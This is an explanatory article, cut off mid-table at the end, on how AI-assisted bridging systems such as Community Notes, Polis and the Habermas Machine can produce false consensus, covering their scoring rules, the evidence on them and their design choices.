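# False consensus in AI systems built to bridge polarised groups

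## What are bridging systems, and what would count as a false consensus?

A bridging system is software that highlights what people on different sides of a divide accept. Social media companies use it to choose which comments or corrections to display, and governments use it in public consultations, where thousands of people may comment on a draft law or a planned road. Since 2022, researchers have also built versions in which a language model reads participants' opinions and drafts a text for all of them to endorse. The designers hope to uncover agreement that ordinary politics hides. The danger is a false consensus, which is reported or apparent agreement that a group's members do not share, or share only because someone omitted, blurred or discouraged dissent.

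### Deliberation, polarisation and the feed

Deliberation is structured discussion in which people give one another reasons, and may change their minds, before a group decides. A poll or vote only counts the preferences people already have. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that deliberation transforms disagreement instead of suppressing it, leaving participants better informed, more tolerant of opposing views and readier to accept outcomes they did not want. It is also expensive, and citizens' assemblies, which bring together members of the public to advise on a policy, typically seat between 50 and 200 people. Anyone can contribute to an open comment period, but most contributors state their views without engaging with anyone else's. Much of the interest in software comes from the lack of a process that combines deliberation with mass participation.

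Polarisation has two common meanings. Issue polarisation is the distance between people's positions. Affective polarisation is the dislike and distrust between camps, which survey researchers often measure by asking respondents to rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100 and taking the difference. Either kind can be high while the other is low, since neighbours may get on well despite wanting opposite things, and rival parties may loathe each other over small policy differences. A system can therefore make camps less hostile without bringing them closer on the issue, so a fall in hostility is not evidence of agreement.

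Bridging systems began largely as a response to social media feeds, most of which rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and shares. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes one way this can favour extreme content. Users with more extreme views engage more actively, the ranking counts their activity as popularity, and the posts they like then reach users with milder views, some of whom click on them too. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's (now X's) algorithm chose for each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The algorithm's selection expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard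 deviations, and users wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that X's feed tended to promote posts at odds with users' stated values. They suspect that replies are partly responsible, because people often reply to object.

It is less certain whether feeds make whole societies more polarised. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no effect on political attitudes from restoring chronological order or reducing reshared posts. It also summarises a later experiment on X in which changing the ranking did reduce polarised attitudes.

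In a 2022 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Aviv Ovadya argued that engagement ranking rewards divisive behaviour with attention. To counter this, he proposed bridging-based ranking, which orders statements, comments or posts by approval across groups that usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) extended the idea to anything that directs people's attention, including consultation platforms and human facilitators. Its stated goal is to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, "creating space for productive conflict ...". Ovadya and Thorburn reject the idea that this means moving everyone to a homogeneous centre. By their standard, a system could succeed without changing anyone's mind about the issue, for instance by showing people that their opponents' values are closer to their own than they had thought.

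Many bridging systems rely on approval from both sides as their signal. The proposers of these systems write that such approval requires only a positive response, "potentially in spite of substantive disagreement". By their own account, then, a high bridging score does not establish consensus, and it becomes misleading when a platform, a journalist or a ministry treats it as if it did.

### Three families of system

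Ranking rules reorder or filter what people have already written. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. *Community Notes* (2025) explains that the algorithm favours notes that appeal to raters who have disagreed in the past. Opinion maps show the full range of participants' views. One example is Polis, an open-source platform that Taiwan has used for consultations on digital policy. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and an algorithm groups people who voted alike and shows how each group voted.

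AI mediators write new text. The Habermas Machine, the most studied of them, pairs a language model that drafts candidate group statements with a second model that predicts whether participants will endorse them, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *Habermolt* (2026) describes Polis as showing the structure of a disagreement and the Habermas Machine as distilling a single statement. A Polis statement is easier for an outsider to check because it has an author and a record of votes from each opinion group. No participant wrote the AI mediator's statement, so an outsider has to compare it with everything the participants said.

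### A different "false consensus"

Psychologists use a similar term, the false consensus effect, for people's tendency to see their own choices as more common than people who chose otherwise see them. Ross and colleagues coined the term in the 1970s. *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* (Choi and Cha, 2019) describes the usual test, in which participants pick one of two options and then estimate what share of their peers would pick each. Among 70 American undergraduates, those who expected a female president within a decade thought that about 46% of students agreed, while those who did not expect one estimated 22%. The effect does not require either group to believe it is the majority. An earlier meta-analysis of 155 tests found the effect reliable and of moderate size.

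A false consensus in a bridging system is a fault in a collective result, whereas the psychological false consensus effect is one person's error in estimating what others think. A woman who knows that half her neighbours oppose a road does not show the effect, but the local paper may still wrongly report that the neighbourhood has agreed to it.

People also make the opposite mistake of seeing too little agreement. Enríquez and colleagues note in their review of the evidence that partisans systematically overestimate how extreme their opponents are. Some agreement is hidden, and a system that finds it has found a real consensus.

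### Kinds of agreement, and one road

Whether an agreement is false depends on what kind of agreement is claimed. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) distinguish three things people may agree on: which values should count most, what effects a policy is likely to have, and what to do. Their example is the Bloomfield Track, a disputed road through World Heritage rainforest in far north Australia. One group, which they call the Pragmatists, put the local community's need for access first, believed the road met that need, and concluded that the road should stay open.

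A simpler, invented example makes the main possibilities easier to compare. A council proposes a road through a forest to a remote village. Most villagers want it for access to the hospital, and conservationists oppose it to protect the forest.

| Outcome | What people share | In the road dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | Values, beliefs about effects, and the choice itself | Both sides come to think that access matters most, that the damage will be slight, and that the council should build |
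| Compromise | An option they can accept, though it may be nobody's favourite | A narrow road, open only to residents and ambulances |
| Common ground | Some statements that leave the main choice open | "Patients from the village should reach hospital sooner" |
| Meta-consensus | Which considerations matter and how they bear on the options | Both sides accept that access and habitat count, and see how each option affects them, but still prefer different options |
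| Settled disagreement | The knowledge that they still differ after a fair hearing | Each side can state the other's case, and the council puts the road to a vote |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. People can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus when each side's reasons were moral and the subject was the basic institutions of society. Dryzek and Niemeyer, drawing on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, point out that people who support religious toleration on different grounds may back different courses of action when a hard case arises. The same could happen with the road. Conservationists who accept it because they expect it to draw traffic away from a more fragile track lose their reason to support it if the traffic doesn't move.

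A bridging system may succeed without producing full agreement. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) treats meta-consensus as something that authentic deliberation ought to produce, and it is compatible with continued division over what to do. In some disputes, little more may be possible. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicts in which coherent moral frameworks support opposite positions and no principled middle ground exists. Its examples of divisive issues include abortion and immigration. A statement that all sides endorse on such a subject deserves closer scrutiny than one on a routine practical matter.

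Every outcome in the table can be genuine. One common way to create a false consensus is to present a weaker outcome as a stronger one, for example by reporting residents' shared concern about hospital journeys under a headline that they support the road.

### Where disagreement can be lost

Disagreement can be lost at five points between the dispute and the published result: when participants and questions are chosen, when the system selects statements, when it words the result, when participants shift their positions under social pressure, and when someone reports the outcome.

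Participation comes first because no later step can recover a view that nobody submitted. The convener sets up the consultation, writes its opening statements and decides which contributions to admit. It may advertise a consultation about a road only to people on the council's mailing list, or ask "How should we build the road?", which gives opponents no way to say they don't want it. *Community Notes* points out that bridging algorithms do nothing about omissions in fact-checking, so a language without volunteers gets no notes. An evaluator can look for missing views by comparing participants with the affected population on their opinion of the road as well as on age and income, since a panel may match the village in every census category and still contain few opponents. The evaluator can also put differently worded questions to random halves of the participants to see how much the agreement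 depends on the wording, and check a log of rejected contributions to see what the convener kept out.

Selection can then remove views that people did submit. A rule that favours cross-group approval ranks divisive statements lower, and in the road dispute these may include statements about the road itself. In a piece for Nieman Lab, proponents of bridging themselves ask whether it could amplify mainstream views "at the expense of minority viewpoints". Comparing the selected statements with the full record of votes can reveal such omissions. If forty villagers all backed a statement about land rights and nothing like it appears among the results, the selection has dropped a view that the consultation had collected.

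Vague wording may create a false consensus if each side reads it differently. Villagers might endorse "Any road must respect the needs of the whole community" as permission to build, while conservationists endorse it as a near-prohibition. A simple check is to ask each side what the sentence implies for a concrete choice, such as whether the council may fell trees along the proposed route. The concern is reasonable, but at least one study did not support it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compared the ambiguity of statements with their cross-group support in four Polis datasets and found no stable positive link. In a further comparison, highly ambiguous statements failed to attract initial opponents and made initial supporters less enthusiastic. However, statements on Polis are written by ordinary participants. A language model that searches for text everyone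 will endorse might find vague wording that attracts broader support. It can also leave out dissent. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that model-written summaries often under-represent minority viewpoints.

Social pressure is harder to see because the participants themselves say they agree. In *The Consensus Paradox*, Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer (2014) draw on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people gave wrong answers to obvious questions after the experimenter's confederates had all done so. They also cite partial evidence for a "spiral of silence", in which people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet and so make the majority look larger than it is. A before-and-after survey cannot separate such effects from persuasion. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues observe that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale after talking to an AI system may have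 reconsidered, or may have been tired, swayed by social influence or deferential to a voice that sounded authoritative. Collecting answers privately helps, especially if researchers ask again some weeks later and ask for reasons. A comparison group that reads the same arguments without learning what everyone else concluded also helps.

Even a sound process can end in a misleading report. "Participants agreed" may mean that 60% did, or that those who stayed to the end did after the objectors had left. An auditor can compare the published account with the votes, abstentions and drop-outs, and ask participants whether it describes their view. Few readers will think to check, because agreement looks like success. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) makes the same point about simulated debates, in which AI agents with assigned values drifted into an "artificial consensus". That evidence concerns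 software agents, not people, but the failure is equally hard to notice in both cases. A false report may also affect debate after the consultation ends. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer propose, as hypotheses to be tested, that after an agreement people stop developing new arguments, forget old ones and grow wary of challenging the norm. If they are right, people would gradually lose the objections that might have exposed a false consensus.

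### Two errors, and the trade between them

Suppressing disagreement and failing to act on real agreement are both errors. A council that wrongly believes residents support its road may spend years fighting them, but if it misses real support, patients have to keep using the old track.

Protecting against either error can make the other more likely. If the council requires approval from every opinion group, it cannot override the conservationists, but a very small group, or a set of fake accounts posing as one, may block a plan that nearly everyone accepts. Requiring agreement across camps creates a similar problem in fact-checking, where critics cited in *Community Notes* warn that it may neglect claims that are contentious but verifiably true or false. Secret ballots reduce conformity but also remove the occasion for people to explain their views to one another. A report that gives each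 objection equal space can make a nearly unanimous finding look like an even split.

Ovadya and Thorburn add that doing nothing has risks too, since engagement-based feeds already direct public attention and people rarely scrutinise them as closely as they do bridging. How much caution is right depends partly on how easily the resulting decision can be reversed. If a council misjudges what a village wants, it can correct a bus timetable the next year much more easily than it can restore a felled forest.

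## How does bridging-based ranking find agreement, and what can it not see?

Bridging-based ranking turns many people's votes into one score per statement. Different scoring rules can pick different winners from the same votes, and every rule discards some information about who objected.

### Three scoring rules and one road

Total approval counts everyone who approves a statement, whichever side they are on. Bridging rules try to improve on it. Max-min agreement sets a statement's score equal to its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, applied it to statements from Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Another bridging rule multiplies the groups' approval rates together. For two groups, A and B, with approval rates *a* and *b*, the formulas are:

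- Total approval = (people in A × *a*) + (people in B × *b*)
- Max-min agreement = the smaller of *a* and *b*
- Product of approval rates = *a* × *b*

Suppose the council with the disputed forest road asks 100 people to vote on three statements. Most of the 60 people in group A want the road, and most of the 40 in group B do not.

| Statement | Approval in A | Approval in B | Total approval | Max-min agreement | Product |
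|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Build the road" | 95% (57 people) | 20% (8 people) | **65** | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| "Consult residents first" | 60% (36 people) | 65% (26 people) | 62 | **0.60** | **0.39** |
| "No road" | 5% (3 people) | 90% (36 people) | 39 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

Ranking by total approval picks "Build the road", and both bridging rules pick "Consult residents first". The bridging rules ignore group size, so group B would have the same power to block with 4 members as with 40.

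The two bridging rules can rank the same statements differently. For example, half of each group might approve one statement, while 90% of A and 45% of B approve another. Max-min agreement ranks the first statement higher (0.50 against 0.45) because it counts only the lowest group approval rate. The product ranks the second higher (0.405 against 0.25). Both rules give a score of zero to any statement that nobody in one of the groups approves.

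### What the winning score hides

After "Consult residents first" wins, the groups are still as far apart on the road as before, with 95% approval in one and 20% in the other. If the council publishes only the top statement, the village will appear fairly united, although the full table would show agreement on a next step and little else.

A group's approval rate also doesn't show which members withheld approval. The 24 people in group A who did not approve the winner may include all 12 whose homes lie on the route, but the score would be 0.60 either way. Only three people in group A did not approve "Build the road", so at least nine of those 12 householders must want it built. Perhaps they have already agreed to sell and dread another year of meetings.

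Now suppose the council counts the 12 householders as a separate group. "Consult residents first" has no support in that group, so its max-min score falls from 0.60 to zero. "Build the road" wins with 0.20, although nobody has changed a vote. The product rule gives the same reversal. Whoever defines the groups therefore strongly influences what the system reports as common ground.

Konya and colleagues found that when they divided participants by age, gender, religiosity and so on, low approval in a single subgroup could eliminate a statement that had support on both sides of the main conflict. The approval estimate might also be wrong, because participants voted on only a sample of statements and software predicted their other votes. The team therefore also admitted statements that scored well under the method used by Community Notes, which needs no predefined groups.

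### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes infers each rater's viewpoint from that person's past ratings. Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. One can picture the results as an enormous table with a row for each rater, a column for each note and most cells empty. A technique called matrix factorisation finds a few numbers for every rater and every note that together reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the model for rater *u* and note *n*:

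predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

- **μ** is the average, or how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- **iᵤ** is the rater's tendency to be generous or harsh.
- **iₙ** is the note's quality, meaning approval that the other terms do not explain.
- **fᵤ × fₙ** is the rater's viewpoint times the note's viewpoint. Each is a position on a line with zero in the middle. The product is positive when rater and note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

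X uses the quality term to decide whether to show a note, and a high value requires approval across viewpoints. Suppose, for simplicity, that the average is 0.5, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and each rater is at either +0.8 or −0.8. If everyone at +0.8 rates a note 1 and everyone at −0.8 rates it 0, a note viewpoint of 0.625 accounts for all the ratings, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and the quality term stays at zero. If both sides rate the note 1, any viewpoint that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other, so the quality term has to supply the missing 0.5.

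A harder case is a note that only one side has rated. Its approval might reflect either quality or a shared viewpoint, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. The algorithm favours the viewpoint explanation because it penalises large values for both, and the penalty on quality is five times heavier. In the simplified example, many ratings of 1 from the +0.8 side alone give the note a quality of only about 0.12, below the 0.40 that X requires. In the 2022 version, a note at or below −0.08 was labelled "not helpful", and a note between the two thresholds stayed at "needs more ratings".

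"Quality" here means breadth of approval. A false note that people on both sides found congenial could also score well.

### The 2022 evidence

Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first the system selected a note if at least 84% of the note's raters found it helpful, a threshold that a large partisan majority could meet on its own. Twitter replaced that rule with the bridging algorithm at the end of February 2022.

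Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested notes on users outside the programme. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, those who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than those who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. The survey used only 38 notes across all the methods, so the size of the gap between these two is uncertain. In a second survey of 15,935 people, in April 2022, 46 notes that scored well under the algorithm reduced agreement by about 26%.

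The bridging algorithm selected notes that had support from both parties, but that support was uneven. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans.

### How often X shows a note

X now shows about one in ten proposed Community Notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed the public record up to March 2025. Of the notes arguing that a post was misleading, 11.97% reached "helpful" status and appeared on X, 2.81% received a negative verdict from raters, and 85.22% had no verdict. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found that 10.85% of 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings had "helpful" status in June 2026.

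The rate is lower on subjects that divide the parties. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same period, which ran from a month before each vote to a week after it:

| Election | Share of election notes shown | Share of all notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
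| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

People of all parties dislike scams, frauds and impersonation, and X showed 39% of the notes about them. But many notes on prominent politicians and their allies never appear. Among Elon Musk's posts with at least one proposed note, 3% displayed one, and for Kamala Harris's campaign account the share was below 0.1%.

These gaps do not prove that X is withholding good notes, since partisans may write worse notes during elections. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's stronger argument is that the algorithm, by design, cannot register a note's accuracy if one side dislikes the note. EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026) reports a more direct check. NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, looked at posts on X with false claims about the November 2026 US midterm elections and found notes on only 13 of them. That count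 shows a lack of coverage, but it does not distinguish posts whose notes lost a vote from posts for which nobody wrote a note.

Missing notes often reflect a shortage of raters. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the penalty on the quality term works as if each note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If *r* is the average approval left after allowing for the raters' habits and viewpoints, and *k* is the number of ratings, then:

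quality = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 9)

A note with an average of 0.5 would need 36 ratings to reach the threshold. This stops X from publishing notes because of a few friendly votes, but it also holds back notes that nobody disputes. Laprevotte reconstructed the core algorithm and examined 529,847 notes that had failed only the quality threshold. About a third (33.7%) would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had, but among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

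This shortage affects small languages most. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X showed 7.76% of notes in Greek script. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the rate rose to 11.68%, slightly above the global figure.

### More than one political divide

The Community Notes model places everyone on a single line, while many countries have several political divides. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the line also reflects political divides outside the United States. They estimated the politics of X users in 13 countries from the members of parliament they followed, and compared these estimates with the viewpoints the model inferred. The line matched the main political divide fairly well in every country. In the United States, that divide was between left and right. In Japan and Brazil, the line also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions.

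When the model places raters on a line that mixes different kinds of disagreement, their positions can misrepresent who disagrees with whom. If the line combines economic views with distrust of elites, a left-wing critic of institutions and a right-wing defender of them might land on the same spot. The model would then treat a note they both liked as the choice of one camp.

Andreou and Sirivianos looked for a second line by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings. Adding it improved predictions of ratings left out of the fit, while a third line added almost nothing. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions, because notes about Covid and the war in Ukraine lie furthest along it. However, they had no direct measure of raters' trust, and they acknowledge that regional or language differences may explain part of the pattern.

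The second divide strongly affects which notes X shows. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Adding a second line to the algorithm would not by itself get the unpublished notes shown, because their quality scores were also low in the two-line model. But it would let X distinguish a note that few people like from a note that one camp likes and another rejects.

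The 11.7% that X published may create false consensus. They won support from both left and right but still split raters along another divide, so readers would be wrong to assume that they were acceptable to everyone.

### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in the following year. In June 2026, one system, the Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one.

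Miller and colleagues belong to the Community Notes team, which built the Community Writer. The writer runs under several accounts, and DiResta (2026) says in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X therefore writes much of the material and also operates the algorithm that selects from it, although its writer goes through the same public interface and scoring as everyone else's. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines a newer format, in which an AI drafts a note after someone flags a post and human contributors rate the draft.

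The Community Writer looks for likely agreement before anyone has voted:

1. A model predicts which posts will end up with a "helpful" note. From the largest pool of candidate posts, it passes only 17.1%.
2. Language models research those posts and draft notes. One of them has had extra training on what people previously found helpful.
3. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval.
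4. After submission, a further model checks the incoming ratings every minute. It can delete a note after as few as three ratings if success looks unlikely.

This saves volunteers' time, which is scarce. Miller and colleagues calculate that a rating given to one of the writer's notes has a 29% chance of contributing to a displayed note, compared with 17% for notes by the best human writers. But it also leaves less of a record of some disputes, because the writer may never draft a note on a contentious post, or may withdraw one before many raters have seen it. Human contributors can still write about any post.

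A writer that seeks approval from all sides might also learn to avoid the contested part of a claim. A field test by Li and Bakker (2026), *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, offers some evidence against this. They compared 1,614 notes that their AI writer submitted between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, although the advantage shrank towards both extremes. Critical raters complained of missing key points about as often for AI notes (38.4%) as for human notes (39.0%). They were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

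X nevertheless showed 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. At the time, AI writers could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker included only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher quality scores than the human notes.

### Is a withheld note a false consensus?

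When X withholds a note on a misleading post, the post stays uncorrected and most readers never learn that anyone objected. They also cannot tell whether raters disagreed, too few people voted, or nobody wrote a note. This is usually not false consensus, because X does not claim agreement when it withholds a note.

A reader used to seeing notes on false posts may assume that nobody disputes a post without one. Andreou and Sirivianos cite 2020 work by Pennycook and colleagues on a similar effect, the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate.

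A false consensus in the full sense could arise among the raters themselves. The 2022 algorithm ran twice, and after the first run it discarded raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with those whose own notes had scored badly. These filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. Wojcik and colleagues wanted to keep very low-quality raters from influencing the scores, but the final scores reflected agreement only among the raters who remained.

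In September 2022 the programme added a personal incentive called Rating Impact. Contributors gain points when their ratings match a note's final verdict and lose points when they do not, and newcomers must earn enough points before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this led people in the minority camp to vote with the majority. The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well their viewpoints matched those of the notes dropped from 0.792 to 0.525. If these raters were hiding their real opinions, some of the cross-party approval on X is false.

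A more favourable explanation for the same pattern is that people became less partisan. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, also found that raters' estimated viewpoints became less polarised after the earlier switch from the 84% rule to bridging. They suggest that the new algorithm encouraged people to look past their usual loyalties when judging notes. The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 0.32 to 0.39, so they did not simply become more agreeable.

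The decline that Bertani and colleagues measured began in March 2022, six months before the Rating Impact points system existed, which weakens the case against that system. The researchers in each study were unable to assign contributors to different rules at random, and the programme was growing throughout. A better test would be to ask the same people to rate notes privately, with no points at stake, and compare those ratings with their public ones.

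## Who shapes the agreement that a Polis consultation reports?

Polis publishes much more about a disagreement than Community Notes does, but its developers, the convener and the participants all shape its reports. The participants write most of the statements and cast the votes.

### From votes to opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method, which several of them helped to build. A consultation works as follows:

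1. The convener describes the topic and usually writes some opening statements.
2. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's.
3. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree is +1, disagree is −1 and pass is 0. Most people leave before they have seen everything, so many cells stay empty.
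4. The software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, and drops people who voted on fewer than seven statements.
5. A technique called principal component analysis reduces the table to two dimensions. With 100 statements, each person is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. The technique finds the flat surface that lies closest to all the points, and this becomes the map.
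6. A clustering algorithm divides the people on the map into groups, so that each person is as near as possible to the centre of their group. It tries two, three, four and five groups and favours the number that gives the most compact and separate ones.
7. The report lists the statements that best distinguish each group. It can also rank statements by the product of the groups' approval rates, to show what all of them accept.

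The fourth step assigns people opinions they never expressed. Suppose 70 people agree with a statement, 30 disagree and 900 never see it. The average is +0.4, so the software places all 900 on the map as if they mildly agreed. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects to this on democratic grounds. He adds that principal component analysis was not designed for such votes, and that the clustering can put people in a group whose centre is far from their position.

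Filling in averages also pulls people who cast few votes towards the middle of the map. To compensate, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of (all statements ÷ statements that person voted on), so someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves twice as far out. Small and colleagues call their handling of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc".

The invented votes affect only the map and the groups. Approval rates come from the votes people cast, with a small adjustment that sets a group's approval at 50% when none of its members has voted on a statement.

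### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known Polis consultation took place in Taiwan in 2015. The organisers of vTaiwan, a public process for drafting regulations, invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and others to discuss whether Uber should be allowed to operate. According to Small and colleagues, close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements they considered unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The final analysis covered 98 statements and 1,238 people.

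The software found two groups, one for Uber and one against. Both nevertheless supported liability insurance for drivers, fair regulation and better taxi services.

Small and colleagues noticed that agreement on a subject could depend on the wording of the statement. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but accepted that taxi services could improve. The groups also agreed that regulation should be fair but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, so their common ground left the main choice open. It still gave the government a starting point, and vTaiwan followed the online stage with face-to-face discussion.

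The two-dimensional map was a rough summary even of this fairly simple dispute. Its first dimension, which separated supporters of Uber from opponents, captured 22% of the variation in votes, and the second captured 6.2%. This left out about 72%, so two people who appeared close together on the map could still have disagreed on many statements.

### What the developers decided

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) is the largest study of Polis data. Gelauff searched the web for past consultations, obtained usable data from 271, and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear period of activity. These contain about 6.9 million votes, and the median consultation had 332 participants and 128 statements. They are not a random sample, since the study includes only consultations with public data, and a single Slovak organisation ran 22 of them.

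The developers limited the number of groups to between two and five, so the clustering step cannot find that a public forms a single group. If participants have no serious divide, the software still splits them in two, and the two groups will agree on most things. A report that "both groups agree" would then suggest agreement across a divide that barely existed. Too few groups can also hide a real divide by absorbing a small camp into a larger one, as could happen to the 12 householders on the route of the council's road.

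The developers also decided which statements participants are most likely to see next. The software draws statements at random, but gives each one a weight:

weight = [agree rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes on the statement so far. *E* is larger for statements that help separate people on the map. The last term gives new statements a boost that shrinks as votes arrive.

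The formula gives more weight to statements that people agree with. Gelauff calculates that if two statements have the same *E* and ten votes each, one that everyone agreed with has 121 times the weight of one that everyone disagreed with. After 30 votes each, it has 961 times the weight. A few early passes can also keep a statement from being shown for a long time. The weighting saves participants from spending time on unpopular ideas, but it also gives popular statements more of the votes. The share of "agree" votes therefore overstates how popular the full set of statements was.

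Polis chose statements with equal probability until it introduced the weighting in January 2018, and a coding error brought equal probability back from March 2025 to July 2026.

Polis also automatically records participants as agreeing with the statements they write. Gelauff used these participants' other votes to predict whether they actually agreed, which was possible for about half of the statements that participants wrote. The prediction was disagreement in 18.5% of those cases, though this figure rests on predictions rather than the participants' own answers. The automatic vote has little effect on a statement with hundreds of votes but more on one with ten.

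### What conveners let in

Conveners wrote a median of 23 opening statements. Participants disagreed with these more often (29.4% of votes) than with statements by other participants (17.0%), which suggests that conveners did not choose bland statements to produce a pleasing result. Gelauff cannot tell whether the conveners were bolder or participants imitated the agreeable statements they had already seen.

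Pentland and Tsai (2024) argue in *Toward building deliberative digital media* that Polis encourages people to write comments that will attract votes, which may explain why people draft statements with both sides in mind. Such drafting could be a sincere search for common ground, or it could keep an unpopular objection from being put to a vote.

Conveners have more control over what participants add. Of the 115 consultations with a known moderation policy, 59 showed a new statement only after the convener approved it. In the others, statements appeared at once, but the convener could remove them later. Authors received no notice either way.

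Across the consultations that Gelauff could classify, conveners rejected about 45% of submitted statements. Fewer than half of the submitted statements received a vote from another participant. A few very large consultations account for much of this, since in the median consultation other participants voted on nearly 90% of statements. The overall figures therefore don't show that a typical convener discards half of what people write, and a reader assessing a particular consultation needs the figure for that consultation.

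Gelauff compared 1,212 statements that conveners rejected after at least ten votes with other statements from the same consultations. Agreement with the rejected statements was 9.3 percentage points lower, mostly because more people had passed on them, and disagreement was not significantly higher. This is more consistent with conveners removing confusing or off-topic statements than with conveners suppressing controversy. But the comparison cannot include statements that conveners blocked before anyone could vote.

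Conveners also decide where to advertise and whom to remind, and the vote table records neither choice.

### What participants see

The median first visit lasted about four minutes and produced 28 votes. Roughly one participant in twelve came back.

The convener affected how much of the discussion each participant voted on. The median participant voted on 93% of the statements when only a small number were available, but on just 15% in open-ended consultations, where statements kept accumulating. Two people who each vote on a random 15% of 200 statements will have only four or five in common, on average. The software can still place them close together, but largely because it has filled in their missing votes with averages.

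Timing also matters. Small and colleagues point out that early participants do not see later statements unless they return. If the first people to arrive are mostly villagers and the conservationists' statements come in a week later, many villagers will never vote on those statements.

### Why the groups cannot be rebuilt

Gelauff could not reproduce the groups that Polis had reported, even with the complete votes and the program's source code. While a consultation is open, the software repeatedly recalculates the map, starting each time from the previous map and groups. It changes the number of groups displayed only after a new number has come out best several times in a row. This keeps the display steady for participants, but it also makes the final groups depend on the order in which votes and moderation decisions arrived and on when each recalculation took place. The exported files contain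 the last state but not the earlier states that led to it.

Gelauff therefore ran the clustering afresh on the final votes, with the same limit of two to five groups:

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 consultations) | Recalculated from the final votes (112 consultations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
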